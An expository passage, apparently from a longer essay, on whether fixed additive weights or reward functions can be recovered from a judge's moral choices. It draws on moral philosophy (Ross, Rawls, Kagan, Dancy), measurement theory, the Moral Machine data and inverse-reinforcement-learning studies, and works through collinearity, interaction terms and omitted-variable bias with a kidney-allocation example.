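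W. D. Ross set out the classic version of this view in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which introduced the idea of prima facie duties. He imagined a case where keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would do 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thought that one should still keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. Yet he denied that any general rule fixes the relative strength of duties. Keeling explains in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that, on Ross's view, the reasons determine what one ought to do, and judgement is needed only to discern which option they favour. For Ross, a weighting that fitted someone's past verdicts might not fit the next one.

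John Rawls called such views intuitionism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). An intuitionist in his sense accepts several principles that may conflict, has no rule for ranking them, and so settles on whatever balance seems most nearly right. Rawls drew curves through combinations of equality and total welfare that a person finds equally just. The slope of a curve at any point shows the relative weight of the two principles there. In his example the slope changes, so the less equality there is, the more extra welfare it takes to make up for a further small loss of equality. A fixed exchange rate between equality and welfare couldn't produce such curves, though adding a function of one to a function of the other could.

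Two people can accept the same principles and weigh them quite differently. Rawls didn't think this made intuitionism irrational, but he objected that the weights are an essential part of a conception of justice, and that rational discussion ends if nobody can explain how to set them. An observer who recovered a person's weights would describe how that person balances the principles, but wouldn't give the explanation Rawls wanted.

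Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, tries to connect the weights with decision theory. As Schwarz explains in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, the weight of a reason for choosing A over B is how much learning it raises the expected difference in value between A and B. Suppose A and B are alike except that A may have a dependant, which the judge values at 2.5 life-years. If he has a 20 per cent chance of having one, A is ahead by 0.5 life-years on average. Learning that he does have one puts him ahead by 2.5, so the reason has a weight of 2. If the chance was 80 per cent, the same fact has a weight of only 0.5.

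Sher defines two reasons as independent if learning either one leaves the weight of the other unchanged, and proves that the weights of independent reasons add up. If two reasons are not independent, their combined weight is the weight of the first plus the weight the second has once the first is known. For example, "he has a young child" and "he has a dependant" overlap, so the second adds nothing once the first is known.

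Schwarz objects that nobody can say what the probabilities in this model are. Sher takes them to be the ones a person uses while deliberating, but chooses them to fit intuitions about how strong a reason is. To make "murder is wrong" a very strong reason against murder, Sher has to give it a deliberative probability close to zero. If the probabilities have no basis apart from these intuitions, an observer can't check which reasons are independent, and so can't use the theorem to decide which of a judge's considerations to add together.

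*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) represents a moral theory without numerical weights, by stating which properties of the options matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. A weighted sum is the special case in which the same properties matter in every context and sets of them are ranked by their total weight. Dietrich and List show that this scheme can represent a very large class of moral theories, so the fact that someone's moral view fits it is no evidence that she has fixed weights.

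Dietrich and List also point out that two moral theories can give the same verdict in every case for different reasons. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may recommend the same acts as someone who believes in duties. Dietrich and List compare this to rival scientific theories that predict the same observations. So a weighting that fits all of a judge's verdicts may not reflect her reasons for them.

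### Considerations whose weight depends on the case

An observer who shows a judge two patients differing only in life-years assumes that life-years would make the same difference between any other two patients who differ only in that way. Philosophers have used the same method to test moral principles, and the best-known example is from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels invites us to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's, and he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die (*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

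In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) rejects this inference. The inference holds only if a factor that matters anywhere makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise the same. That would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor, but the factors may combine in some other way. Kagan contrasts a man who lets a swimmer drown because rocks would damage his boat with a man who runs a swimmer down because steering away would take his boat onto the rocks. Most people think the second man's act is worse. Someone who accepts both this verdict and Rachels's might rate how bad the four acts are as follows.

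| Motive | He kills | He lets die |
|---|---|---|
| To get an inheritance | 10 | 10 |
| To spare his boat | 8 | 5 |

Killing adds nothing in the first row and 3 in the second, so no sum of fixed weights fits both rows. Changing the scale wouldn't help, because the judge ranks killing as worse than letting die with one motive and as equally bad with the other, which violates independence. If Rachels had started with the boats, the same method would have led him to the opposite conclusion.

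A defender of addition can reply that the cases differ because Jones intended to kill and the man in the boat did not. Or perhaps we judge Smith and Jones to be equally bad people, although what Smith did was worse. These replies may be right, but each requires a feature, such as intention, that wasn't on the original list.

Jonathan Dancy argues against a related assumption, that a consideration has the same force wherever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls this assumption atomism and Dancy's rejection of it holism. In his examples, a promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone extracted it by force. A person's enjoyment of something is normally a reason to help him do it, but it is a reason not to help if what he enjoys is humiliating people. Someone's need for help is a weaker reason to help if he has only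 himself to blame.

Someone judging which patient should get a kidney might usually count a long wait in a patient's favour, but give it no weight if he waited only because he turned down earlier kidneys. A single weight on waiting time would then be too high for some patients and too low for others.

Garrett Cullity and Ralf Bader deny that enjoying humiliation is a case of holism. One could say, for instance, that only harmless enjoyment was ever a reason to help. However, the encyclopedia reports that holism may now have the advantage, and that its most widely endorsed support comes from special relationships. If you can save either your own child or two other children, most people think that you may save your own. Holists explain this by saying that being the child's parent strengthens your reason to save her.

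How much this matters for inferring weights depends on how widely context affects reasons. If a few circumstances strengthen or cancel a few considerations, an observer can list them. Dancy argues that no finite set of principles captures how reasons vary with context, a view known as particularism. If he is right, a judge's verdicts could all be correct even though no finite list of features would reproduce them. The encyclopedia calls the step from holism to particularism doubtful, and several holists reject it.

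The available options can also change a verdict. Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest never takes the largest piece of cake. If the plate holds a large, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium one. Without the large piece, the medium one is the largest, so she must take the small one. No single ranking of the pieces explains both choices, so no reward that depends only on the piece can explain them, whether or not it is a sum. A feature that describes a piece's relation to the others, such as "largest on the plate", solves this problem. But Dietrich and List warn that if each option's description includes the whole situation, no option ever occurs twice, and any set of choices becomes trivially consistent.

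### What one asks the judge

The weights may also depend on whether the judge is asked which act is better or which acts are permissible. Suppose you can save a child from a fire only by suffering severe burns. Many people think that saving the child is better but that you may stand by. If the child's life has a weight of 100, the first judgement implies that avoiding the burns has a weight below 100. The second implies a weight of at least 100, if an act is permissible only when no alternative has stronger reasons in its favour.

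Some philosophers conclude that each reason has two weights. Its *justifying* weight is its power to make an act permissible, and its *requiring* weight is its power to make the alternatives wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, avoiding burns has 500 units of justifying weight and 5 of requiring weight, while the child's life has 100 of each. Standing by is permissible because the justifying weight of avoiding burns (500) exceeds the requiring weight of the child's life (100). Saving the child is also permissible, because the justifying weight of the child's life (100) exceeds the requiring weight of avoiding burns (5). On one version of the view, saving the child is also better, since it has more requiring weight. An observer could therefore find one fixed set of weights in a judge's verdicts about what is better and another in her verdicts about what is permissible, but would get meaningless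 weights if he combined the two kinds of verdict.

### Addition among fundamental reasons

According to the encyclopedia, philosophers universally reject the claim that all reasons add up. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but rain makes heat more bearable, so the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone. Keeling shows that no weights can represent a case in which a person ought to run if there is both heat and rain, or neither, but not if there is only one. Suppose heat has weight w₁ and rain has weight w₂, each factor counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and a negative total means staying at home. Staying at home in heat without rain then requires w₁ − w₂ < 0, and staying at home in rain without heat requires w₂ − w₁ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

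The usual reply is that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable. If the observer used misery as the feature, there would be nothing left to combine. Chris Tucker defends a principle of this kind, which the encyclopedia calls Restricted Addition. Under this principle, fundamental reasons that don't overlap always add up, as long as one holds fixed whatever strengthens, weakens or cancels them. Ralph Wedgwood has argued for a similar principle from decision theory.

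Restricted Addition is compatible with much of what Dancy says, because it allows the weights to differ between contexts. It would help an observer only if he knew which considerations are fundamental and which circumstances to hold fixed. Keeling remarks that, without an agreed list of ultimate reasons, a defender of addition can always dismiss a counterexample as concerning derivative reasons. The lack of such a list also makes the principle hard to apply.

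Keeling therefore offers an argument that doesn't depend on unusual interactions. In some cases, either of two reasons is enough to settle what one ought to do, while in others it takes both. If these are the only reasons and their weights are equal, the presence of one balances the absence of the other. A rule that an act is right when the reasons balance handles the first kind of case, and a rule that it is wrong handles the second, but no single rule handles both. One could add a constant in favour of acting or against it, but Keeling objects that the two kinds of case need different constants and that nothing explains the difference.

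This is less of a problem for comparisons between two options. Suppose our judge values an advantage of five life-years at 1.0 and an advantage of two dependants at 1.0, and patient A may have either or both. If A's rival has waited five years longer, which is worth 0.5, either advantage is enough for the judge to favour A. If the rival has waited twelve years longer, which is worth 1.2, A needs both. The weights are the same in both comparisons, and the difference in the rival's waiting time provides the explanation that Keeling finds missing.

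### Priorities that no weight can express

Some moral views don't allow trade-offs. Rawls considered ranking principles in *lexical* order, in which a lower principle counts only once the higher one is satisfied. Dictionaries order words in a similar way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. A judge who always puts dependants first ranks patients this way.

Suppose a judge always favours the patient with more dependants, and an observer models her with a weighted sum in which each dependant counts as W life-years. If one patient has an extra dependant and the other would gain more than W extra life-years, the sum favours the second patient but the judge favours the first. With a larger W, the error still occurs, but only at larger differences in life-years. If life-years can differ by at most 39, a weight of 40 reproduces every verdict, but if the difference has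 no upper limit, no finite weight does.

The same is true of absolute prohibitions. The encyclopedia suggests that killing an innocent person to save two strangers would be wrong, but that doing so to save a billion people would presumably be permissible. Someone who thinks the killing is wrong no matter how many people it would save can't have a finite weight on killing, because a large enough number of lives would outweigh it.

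A sum that isn't a weighted sum can sometimes represent such a view. If y is the number of life-years, the total

dependants + y/(1 + y)

always puts dependants first, because y/(1 + y) never reaches 1. But since no number of life-years balances a dependant, solvability fails, and the sum is no longer close to unique. Any other rising curve that stays between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking, so the shape of the curve says nothing about the judge. The trick also depends on dependants coming in whole numbers. As Debreu pointed out in 1954, if both features can vary continuously, no real-valued function reproduces a lexical ranking, so the judge has no reward function at all in the usual sense.

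Even where the features have limits, the weight of 40 fails to match a judge who puts the expected number of dependants first once probabilities are involved. With that weight, a 1 per cent chance that a patient has a dependant is worth 0.4 life-years, whereas the judge would let that chance outweigh all 39 life-years.

### Adding interactions as further features

A defender of the feature restriction can answer most of these objections by adding features. In Kagan's cases, let "kills" be 1 if the man kills and 0 if he lets die, and let "greed" be 1 if he acts for an inheritance and 0 if he acts to spare his boat. An *interaction term* is the product of the two, which is 1 only if he kills for an inheritance. Then

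badness = 5 + 3 × kills + 5 × greed − 3 × (kills × greed)

reproduces all four ratings exactly. It is still a weighted sum, now with an extra feature, so the earlier conditions for finding the weights apply to it unchanged. Similarly, Dancy's coerced promise needs a feature for promises and another for promises under coercion, whose weight cancels the first.

*The Composition of Reasons* (2013) proposes that several reasons together form a further, complex reason, and that their combined weight is the weight of that complex reason. On that view, a separate term for each combination may describe how reasons work, as well as helping to fit the data.

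However, the number of terms grows quickly. If each of n features has two values, every group of one or more features can have its own term, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 terms. That is 7 terms for three features, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Adding a constant makes the number of terms equal to the number of possible kinds of option, so some choice of weights can give each kind any reward. Some choice of weights would therefore fit the ranking that violated double cancellation, or even a ranking of the patients made by drawing lots.

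Once every interaction among the features is included, the restriction no longer rules out any reward function. With ten yes-or-no features, an observer could meet the spanning condition only with comparisons that link all 1,024 kinds of patient, and knowing the rewards of 1,023 of them would not determine the reward of the last. The kidney example, with 3,600 possible patients, would need 3,599 terms, so the observer would again have one unknown for each patient except the one whose reward is set to zero.

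A compromise is to allow interactions only between pairs of features, so that ten features need 55 weights instead of 1,023. This is reasonable if, as moderate holists believe, a few circumstances modify a few considerations. The weaker axiom of Cousins and colleagues makes a similar allowance. The observer could also replace addition with another fixed rule. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, review such non-additive representations and describe the uniqueness results for them as more complex. In either case the observer must decide in advance which forms of combination to allow, and will infer the wrong weights for a judge who combines features in some other way.

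Interactions also change what the weights mean. In the formula for Kagan's cases, killing has a weight of 3, and killing for an inheritance has a weight of −3, as though greed were an excuse. Nobody thinks that. The negative number appears only because the formula treats sparing the boat as the normal case. If we replace "greed" with "boat", which is 1 if the man acts to spare his boat and 0 if he acts for an inheritance, the same four ratings become

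badness = 10 + 0 × kills − 5 × boat + 3 × (kills × boat).

Now killing has a weight of 0. Rachels asked whether killing is in itself worse than letting die, and the fitted weight would support either answer, depending on which motive the observer coded as 0.

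## Features that overlap, so that many weightings fit

Even if a judge adds up fixed weights exactly as the model assumes, an observer may be unable to find those weights because the chosen features overlap. Suppose the observer adds the patient's youth as a feature, measured in years below 70. On the current waiting list, every patient would gain half a life-year for each year of youth, so a 50-year-old would gain 10 life-years and a 30-year-old would gain 20. Our judge gives 0.2 points for each life-year and none for youth. Another judge, who gives 0.1 points for each year of youth and none for life-years, would reach the same total for these two features for every patient on the waiting list, including 2 points for the 50-year-old and 4 for the 30-year-old.

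Any weights a on life-years and b on youth fit perfectly if a/2 + b = 0.1. For example, 0.4 on life-years and −0.1 on youth fit, so the observer can't tell whether the judge counts youth for or against a patient.

Features are *exactly collinear* if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is the same for every option. Here, life-years minus half of youth is 0 for every patient. Adding any multiple of that sum to the reward changes every patient's total by the same amount, so the differences between patients fail the spanning condition.

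Features are *nearly collinear* if such a sum is almost constant. On a real waiting list, patients of the same age differ somewhat in how much they would gain, so the weights are identifiable but hard to estimate. If ρ is the correlation between the differences in life-years and the differences in youth, the observer needs roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many answers to estimate either weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features. That is about ten times as many at a correlation of 0.95 and fifty times as many at 0.99. If he puts the weight on life-years too high, he will usually put the weight on youth too low. Because these errors offset each other, his predictions for similar patients will still be good.

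Software will usually return a single weighting anyway. A common convention is to choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit equally well. In the example, this gives 0.04 per life-year and 0.08 per year of youth, so youth appears to matter more. But if the observer measures youth in decades, the same convention applied to the same answers gives 0.19 per life-year and 0.04 per decade of youth, so youth appears to hardly matter.

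Youth and life-years overlap only for the patients on this list, but other features overlap by definition. If an observer lists the number of children, the number of dependent adults and the total number of dependants, the total is the sum of the other two for every possible patient.

### A redundant feature in the Moral Machine data

Researchers have used a feature of this kind to analyse the best-known collection of moral comparisons, which comes from the Moral Machine website. The site asks visitors what a self-driving car should do if its brakes fail. Each session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes in which the car sacrifices one group of characters to spare another. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to build a system that chooses between such outcomes by pooling those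 people's preferences.

They described each outcome by 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally, illegally or where no rule applies. Each of the other twenty counts the victims of one type, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors or dogs. They then added a twenty-third feature, the number of characters, which is the sum of the twenty counts.

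Because of this overlap, different weightings can fit the same judgements. Suppose an outcome kills two men and a dog. Raising the weight on the number of characters by 1 adds 3 to the total, and lowering the weight on every character type by 1 subtracts 3. These changes cancel out in every other outcome too, so no dilemma could distinguish the new weighting from the original.

Some combinations of weights remain identifiable, given enough suitable answers. The effect of one more male victim is the weight on men plus the weight on the number of characters. This sum is the same in all the weightings that fit, and so is the difference between the weights on men and dogs. But the weight on the number of characters has no meaning by itself, so it doesn't measure how much people care about saving the greatest number.

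Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate weighting for each person, assuming normally distributed noise and choosing the weights that made that person's answers most probable. They describe no penalty or constraint for choosing among weightings that fit equally well, so the choice depends on how the program searches.

Suppose someone cares only about how many characters die and counts each death as −1. If a program starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the fit fastest, the weight on the number of characters will always equal the sum of the twenty weights on character types. With enough data, the program would settle on about −0.95 for the number of characters and −0.05 for each type. It would settle on different weights if it started from random ones.

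This redundancy doesn't affect the system's choices, because the number of characters equals the sum of the counts in every outcome it will compare. The redundancy matters only for interpreting the weights.

A more serious problem is that each person gave only about 14 answers on average, and there are 23 weights to fit. Fourteen comparisons can determine at most 14 independent combinations of weights, which leaves at least nine undetermined. If the 14 lists of feature differences are linearly independent, there is no best-fitting weighting, because some weights make all the answers almost certain and larger multiples of them fit even better. The fitted weights then depend on when the program stops.

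Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few to model an individual accurately. In their simulations with ten features, the fitted models picked the right winner from five alternatives 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per person, and 92.4 per cent after 100. With twenty features, the figures were 74.6 and 88.2 per cent. Each feature varied independently in these simulations, so they show the effect of having too few answers but not of overlap.

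They also point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who predicted answers more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Other people's answers then help to estimate the weights that one person's answers leave undetermined. But no one's answers can separate the effect of the number of characters from the effects of the twenty counts, so the assumed distribution alone determines how weight is divided between them.

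### Drivers and firefighters

Weights inferred from someone's behaviour can reproduce that behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this in Roadworld, a simulation that uses 714 road segments from the Shanghai road network. Each simulated driver has weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and always takes the route with the highest weighted total. Sustainability is the negative of the fuel used, efficiency is the negative of the travel time, and comfort is the negative of a cost that is higher on faster roads. The researchers scaled the three to have similar ranges.

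Their program first learned what each of three values meant from 7,000 comparisons of routes, which recorded how strongly one route was preferred to the other. It recovered all three almost perfectly. To find a driver's weights, it then started with a guess, calculated how often a driver with those weights would use each road segment, and adjusted the weights until the usage matched the real driver's. It did this ten times for each of ten drivers, and the match was exact every time. From any starting point, a driver with the learned weights would take the same route as the real one, except where two routes tied.

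The weights (listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency) matched less well. The last column shows how often the true and learned models gave the same result for random pairs of routes, including routes that neither driver would take.

| True weights | Learned weights | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
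| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel, yet the program gave fuel about a third as much weight as time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that cars use less fuel on faster roads, so routes that save time usually save fuel too. The program can therefore shift weight between time and fuel without changing the best route.

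The average scores for the real drivers' routes support this explanation. One driver gives sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, ignoring fuel, while another gives them weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, ignoring time. Over 1,000 sample trips, the first driver's routes averaged −6.80 on sustainability, −8.99 on comfort and −4.82 on efficiency, and the second driver's averaged −6.77, −9.06 and −4.81. These differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

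In the team's other simulation, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. A firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions, 50 times in a row, and cares about professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible. These values often conflict. For example, if the firefighter knows little about the building, stopping to learn more scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity.

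The researchers tested six firefighters, whose weights ranged from entirely on proximity to entirely on professionalism. When the program was given the true definitions of the two values, it recovered every weight to three decimal places. When it had to learn the definitions too, the weights were off by at most 0.002, even though it learned these definitions less accurately than the ones in Roadworld.

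The overlap may not explain all the errors in Roadworld, because the simulations also differ in how their agents choose. The firefighters are Boltzmann-rational, while the drivers always take the best route. As with error-free verdicts, a range of weights would therefore fit the drivers' behaviour even if fuel and time were unrelated. The overlap presumably extends this range in one direction, but showing how much of the error it explains would require an experiment with noisy drivers.

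Both simulations also gave the program the exact behaviour of the drivers and firefighters, instead of a limited number of recorded trips or fires. With real records, overlapping features would make the weights less precise even if the drivers were noisy.

### When the features are learned as well

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what his features measure. If he tries to infer both the features and the weights from a judge's overall choices, he faces a further ambiguity, even when the features don't overlap.

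Our judge's reward for life-years L and dependants D is 0.2L + 0.5D. We can also write it as

0.2(L + D) + 0.3D.

The features are now "life-years plus dependants" and "dependants", with weights of 0.2 and 0.3. Every patient's reward is the same as before, but the weight on dependants has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3.

The same trick works for any number of features. Let f be the list of features and w the list of weights, and let M be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Replace f by Mf and w by (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Then

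((Mᵀ)⁻¹w)·(Mf) = w·f,

so the new features and weights give every option its old reward. One could even choose M so that the first feature is the judge's whole reward, with a weight of 1, and all the others have a weight of 0. It would then look as though she cared about only one thing.

More data about overall choices can't resolve this ambiguity, since the two descriptions agree on every possible option. Observing several judges doesn't help either, because the same M can transform the features they share and the weights of each judge. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but asking how much a judge cares about dependants is meaningless until someone specifies the features.

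Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting separate comparisons for each value. People first say which route is more sustainable, and by how much, and the program then analyses which routes a driver chooses. The researchers count two sets of learned features as equivalent only if every list of weights ranks the options the same way with both. Features made by mixing the original ones usually fail this test. For example, suppose life-years (L) and dependants (D) have weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Replacing life-years with "life-years plus dependants" and keeping the same weights gives 0.2L + 0.7D, which values a dependant at 3.5 life-years instead of 2.5.

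This solution assumes that people agree on what each value means. The researchers accept that the assumption may fail in a multicultural society, and they give fairness as an example of a value with several meanings. If two people mean different things by fairness, their weights on it may differ only for that reason.

### When the choice between equal fits matters

An overlap that holds only in the data can matter when the observer applies the weights to new cases. Suppose a 30-year-old with heart disease joins the waiting list. A transplant would give him 5 life-years, while a healthier 50-year-old would gain 10. Here are the verdicts for three of the weightings that fitted the old list perfectly.

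| Weight per life-year | Weight per year of youth | 30-year-old's total | 50-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The first weighting gives the kidney to the 50-year-old, and the others give it to the 30-year-old. All of them predicted the past verdicts, so an observer who chose one on that basis would have had no warning that the choice mattered.

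The same can happen in Roadworld. The driver with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 would never accept a longer trip just to save fuel. The learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 imply that she would accept a delay of one unit if it saved more than about three units of fuel. If new cars used less fuel on slow roads, the program might send her on detours she didn't want. Even with the old cars, the two weightings gave different results for 5 per cent of random pairs of routes. Some of these differences may be minor, since the researchers treated totals within 0.04 of each other as a tie, and a tie under one weighting may have been a narrow preference under the other.

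In choices between two options, an overlap won't affect the prediction for a new pair if the pair's feature differences are a weighted sum of differences that the observer has already used. All the weightings that fit his frequencies exactly will then make the same prediction. The pair with the heart patient doesn't meet this condition. The overlap created by the redundant feature in the Moral Machine data never affects predictions, because it holds by definition in every new pair.

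Rolland and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many steps and rewards that needn't be a weighted sum of features. An observer watches two agents with the same reward, each in a different environment, and finds a set of rewards that fit both agents' behaviour. He then trains an agent for a third environment on one of these rewards. Theorem 11 gives the conditions under which this agent is certain to behave optimally by the true reward, whichever reward he chose from the set.

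The condition is that watching a third agent, in the third environment, wouldn't rule out any more rewards. They express it in terms of the ranks of two matrices. With n states, the two agents' value functions contain 2n unknown numbers. If the matrix for their equations has rank r₂, then 2n − r₂ of these numbers remain free. A third agent adds n unknowns and some new equations, and if the larger matrix has rank r₃, then 3n − r₃ numbers remain free. The third agent teaches the observer nothing new exactly when the two counts are equal, which means that

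r₃ − r₂ = n.

If this equation fails, at least one of the rewards that fit will lead to worse than optimal behaviour in the third environment.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition, extended to more than two agents, on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one extra square at each step. The grid's 100 squares and four wind directions make 400 states. The agent can't influence the wind, so no number of agents can identify the reward. Watching agents under different wind patterns still narrowed the set of possible rewards, but agents after the fourth narrowed it no further. With four or more agents, the recovered reward differed from the true one but produced the optimal policy for a new wind pattern. The researchers suspect that four agents were enough because the wind has four possible directions, but they haven't proved it.

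Their investment model gave a similar result without using features. The two observed firms faced productivity shocks with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. The firms' behaviour was far from enough to identify the reward, but it was enough to predict how a firm would invest at a volatility of 0.6.

These guarantees cover only the new environments that meet the condition, so they wouldn't extend to a grid where the agent could change the wind.

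### Comparisons that separate the features

If the features overlap by definition, the observer can drop one without losing anything. Noothigattu and colleagues could have left out the number of characters, and the weight on men would have measured the whole effect of one more male victim. Dropping youth from the kidney example would be riskier. Weights on the remaining features would fit the current list just as well, but they would be wrong for the heart patient if the judge cares about youth.

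The observer can separate youth from life-years by describing patients who differ in only one of them. He might ask the judge to choose between two 50-year-olds who would gain 10 and 5 life-years, and then between a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old who would both gain 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who counts only life-years favours the larger gain in the first pair 73 per cent of the time, while a judge who counts only youth chooses each patient half the time. In the second pair, the judge who counts only life-years chooses each patient half the time, while the judge who counts only youth favours the 30-year-old 88 per cent of the time.

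The Moral Machine includes dilemmas of this kind, such as men against women or old people against young. Unusual cases need an explanation. If the observer says that the 30-year-old would gain only 10 life-years because of heart disease, the judge may react to the disease itself, but if he gives no reason, she may not believe the forecast. Someone who studies drivers' past trips can't invent roads, so he has to look for the rare places where the quickest route uses more fuel.

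A computer can also choose the questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robots that learn from people who attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot sorts features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that don't matter for the task. It detects neglect from how features vary in the demonstrations, and it asks a language model which features are irrelevant.

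The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then shows the person two movements at a time and asks which is better. It chooses each pair so that the answer should give the most information about the weights, so the questions concentrate on the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

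In simulations of two tasks, the robot's behaviour after five questions scored 13 per cent higher on average than with a standard method of choosing questions. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil was pointing at them. In a study with 12 participants, both the new starting assumptions and the explanations improved the results after ten questions. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct sorting of features in that study, so the study didn't test whether a robot can detect neglect in real people's demonstrations.

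The method would need changes before an observer could use it to find moral weights. The researchers measured how good the robot's chosen movements were, and Roadworld shows that good behaviour doesn't require correct weights. Neglect is also different from overlap, because if the person is sitting beside the laptop, demonstrations that avoid one will also avoid the other, and the robot may conclude that the demonstrations taught both features well.

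In the simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. Merker and colleagues explain that a person who attends only to the neglected feature reveals nothing about how to balance it against the rest. One participant said she wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the other factors. In the kidney example, a judge who attended only to dependants would tend to favour the patient with more of them, and her answers wouldn't show how many life-years a dependant is worth.

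Finally, the method relies on someone else's opinion about which features are irrelevant. For a robot carrying coffee, it is reasonable to assume that the distance to an apple doesn't matter. But if an observer assumed that a patient's age doesn't matter, he would conclude that the judges of the original waiting list cared only about life-years, and all their verdicts would fit that conclusion.

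## Features left out, so that the fitted weighting is wrong

An observer can end an ambiguity between two features by dropping one of them. The remaining weights may then be unique but still differ from the judge's. The spanning condition concerns only the listed features, so an observer can meet it while leaving out something the judge cares about.

Suppose that on some waiting list, a patient with one more dependant than another has always waited exactly two years longer. The observer has no record of waiting times, so he lists only life-years and dependants. Our judge still gives 0.2 points per life-year, 0.5 per dependant and 0.1 per year of waiting. If two patients differ by L life-years and D dependants, they also differ by 2D years of waiting, and the difference in their totals is

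0.2L + 0.5D + 0.1 × 2D = 0.2L + 0.7D.

The observer therefore finds weights of 0.2 per life-year and 0.7 per dependant, the only weights on these two features that reproduce all the judge's frequencies exactly. They imply that she values a dependant at 3.5 life-years, but her actual rate is 2.5. Collecting more answers will only make the observer more confident in the wrong figure.

If he had also listed waiting time, the two features would have overlapped, and any weights d on dependants and t on waiting time that satisfied d + 2t = 0.7 would have fitted. Leaving waiting time out is the same as assuming t = 0.

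The mistake shows up when he applies the weights to patients whose waiting times don't follow the old pattern.

| The first patient has | The second patient has | Judge chooses the first | Observer predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 more dependants | 6 more life-years | 45% | 55% |
| 2 more dependants | 4 more life-years, 4 more years of waiting | 45% | 65% |
| 10 more years of waiting | no advantage | 73% | 50% |

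Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the omitted feature has weight v, and each extra unit of a listed feature comes with c extra units of the omitted one, the fitted weight on the listed feature is its true weight plus c × v, which here is 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. The bias can also reverse the weight's sign. If patients had waited six years less for each extra dependant, the fitted weight would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the judge would seem to count dependants against a patient.

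Omitting a feature does less harm if it is unrelated to the listed ones. Suppose that in every pair, one patient has waited ten years longer than the other, and a coin toss decides which. Our judge favours a patient with five extra life-years 88 per cent of the time if he has waited longer and 50 per cent if he hasn't, or 69 per cent overall. The observer infers a weight of 0.16 per life-year, and the same calculation gives about 0.40 per dependant. Both weights are too small because the observer mistakes the effect of the unrecorded waiting times for noise, but the exchange rate of 2.46 life-years per dependant is almost right.

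### Signs that a feature is missing

If the observer suspects that waiting time also affects the judge's choices, he can show the judge two patients who match on every listed feature but have waited for different lengths of time. A judge who used only the listed features would choose each patient half the time. Our judge chooses a patient who has waited ten years longer 73 per cent of the time, and about 20 answers are enough for that frequency to be two standard errors from one half. The original waiting list contains no such pairs, because patients with the same number of dependants have waited the same length of time, so the observer has to invent them or find them at another hospital.

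He can also fit the weights separately to different groups of cases. At a hospital where waiting time is unrelated to dependants, the exchange rate would fall from 3.5 to about 2.5. A change like this shows that the model is wrong, but not that a feature is missing. The rate might also change because the judge gives dependants more weight when patients will live long, and the second hospital has older patients.

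Passing these tests is weak evidence that no feature has been left out. If the judge ignores waiting time in matched pairs, that rules out only waiting time as a missing feature, and an observer can test only the features he has thought of. With millions of answers, however, he can start from the model's errors and look for features that would explain them.

### Features found from a neural network's predictions

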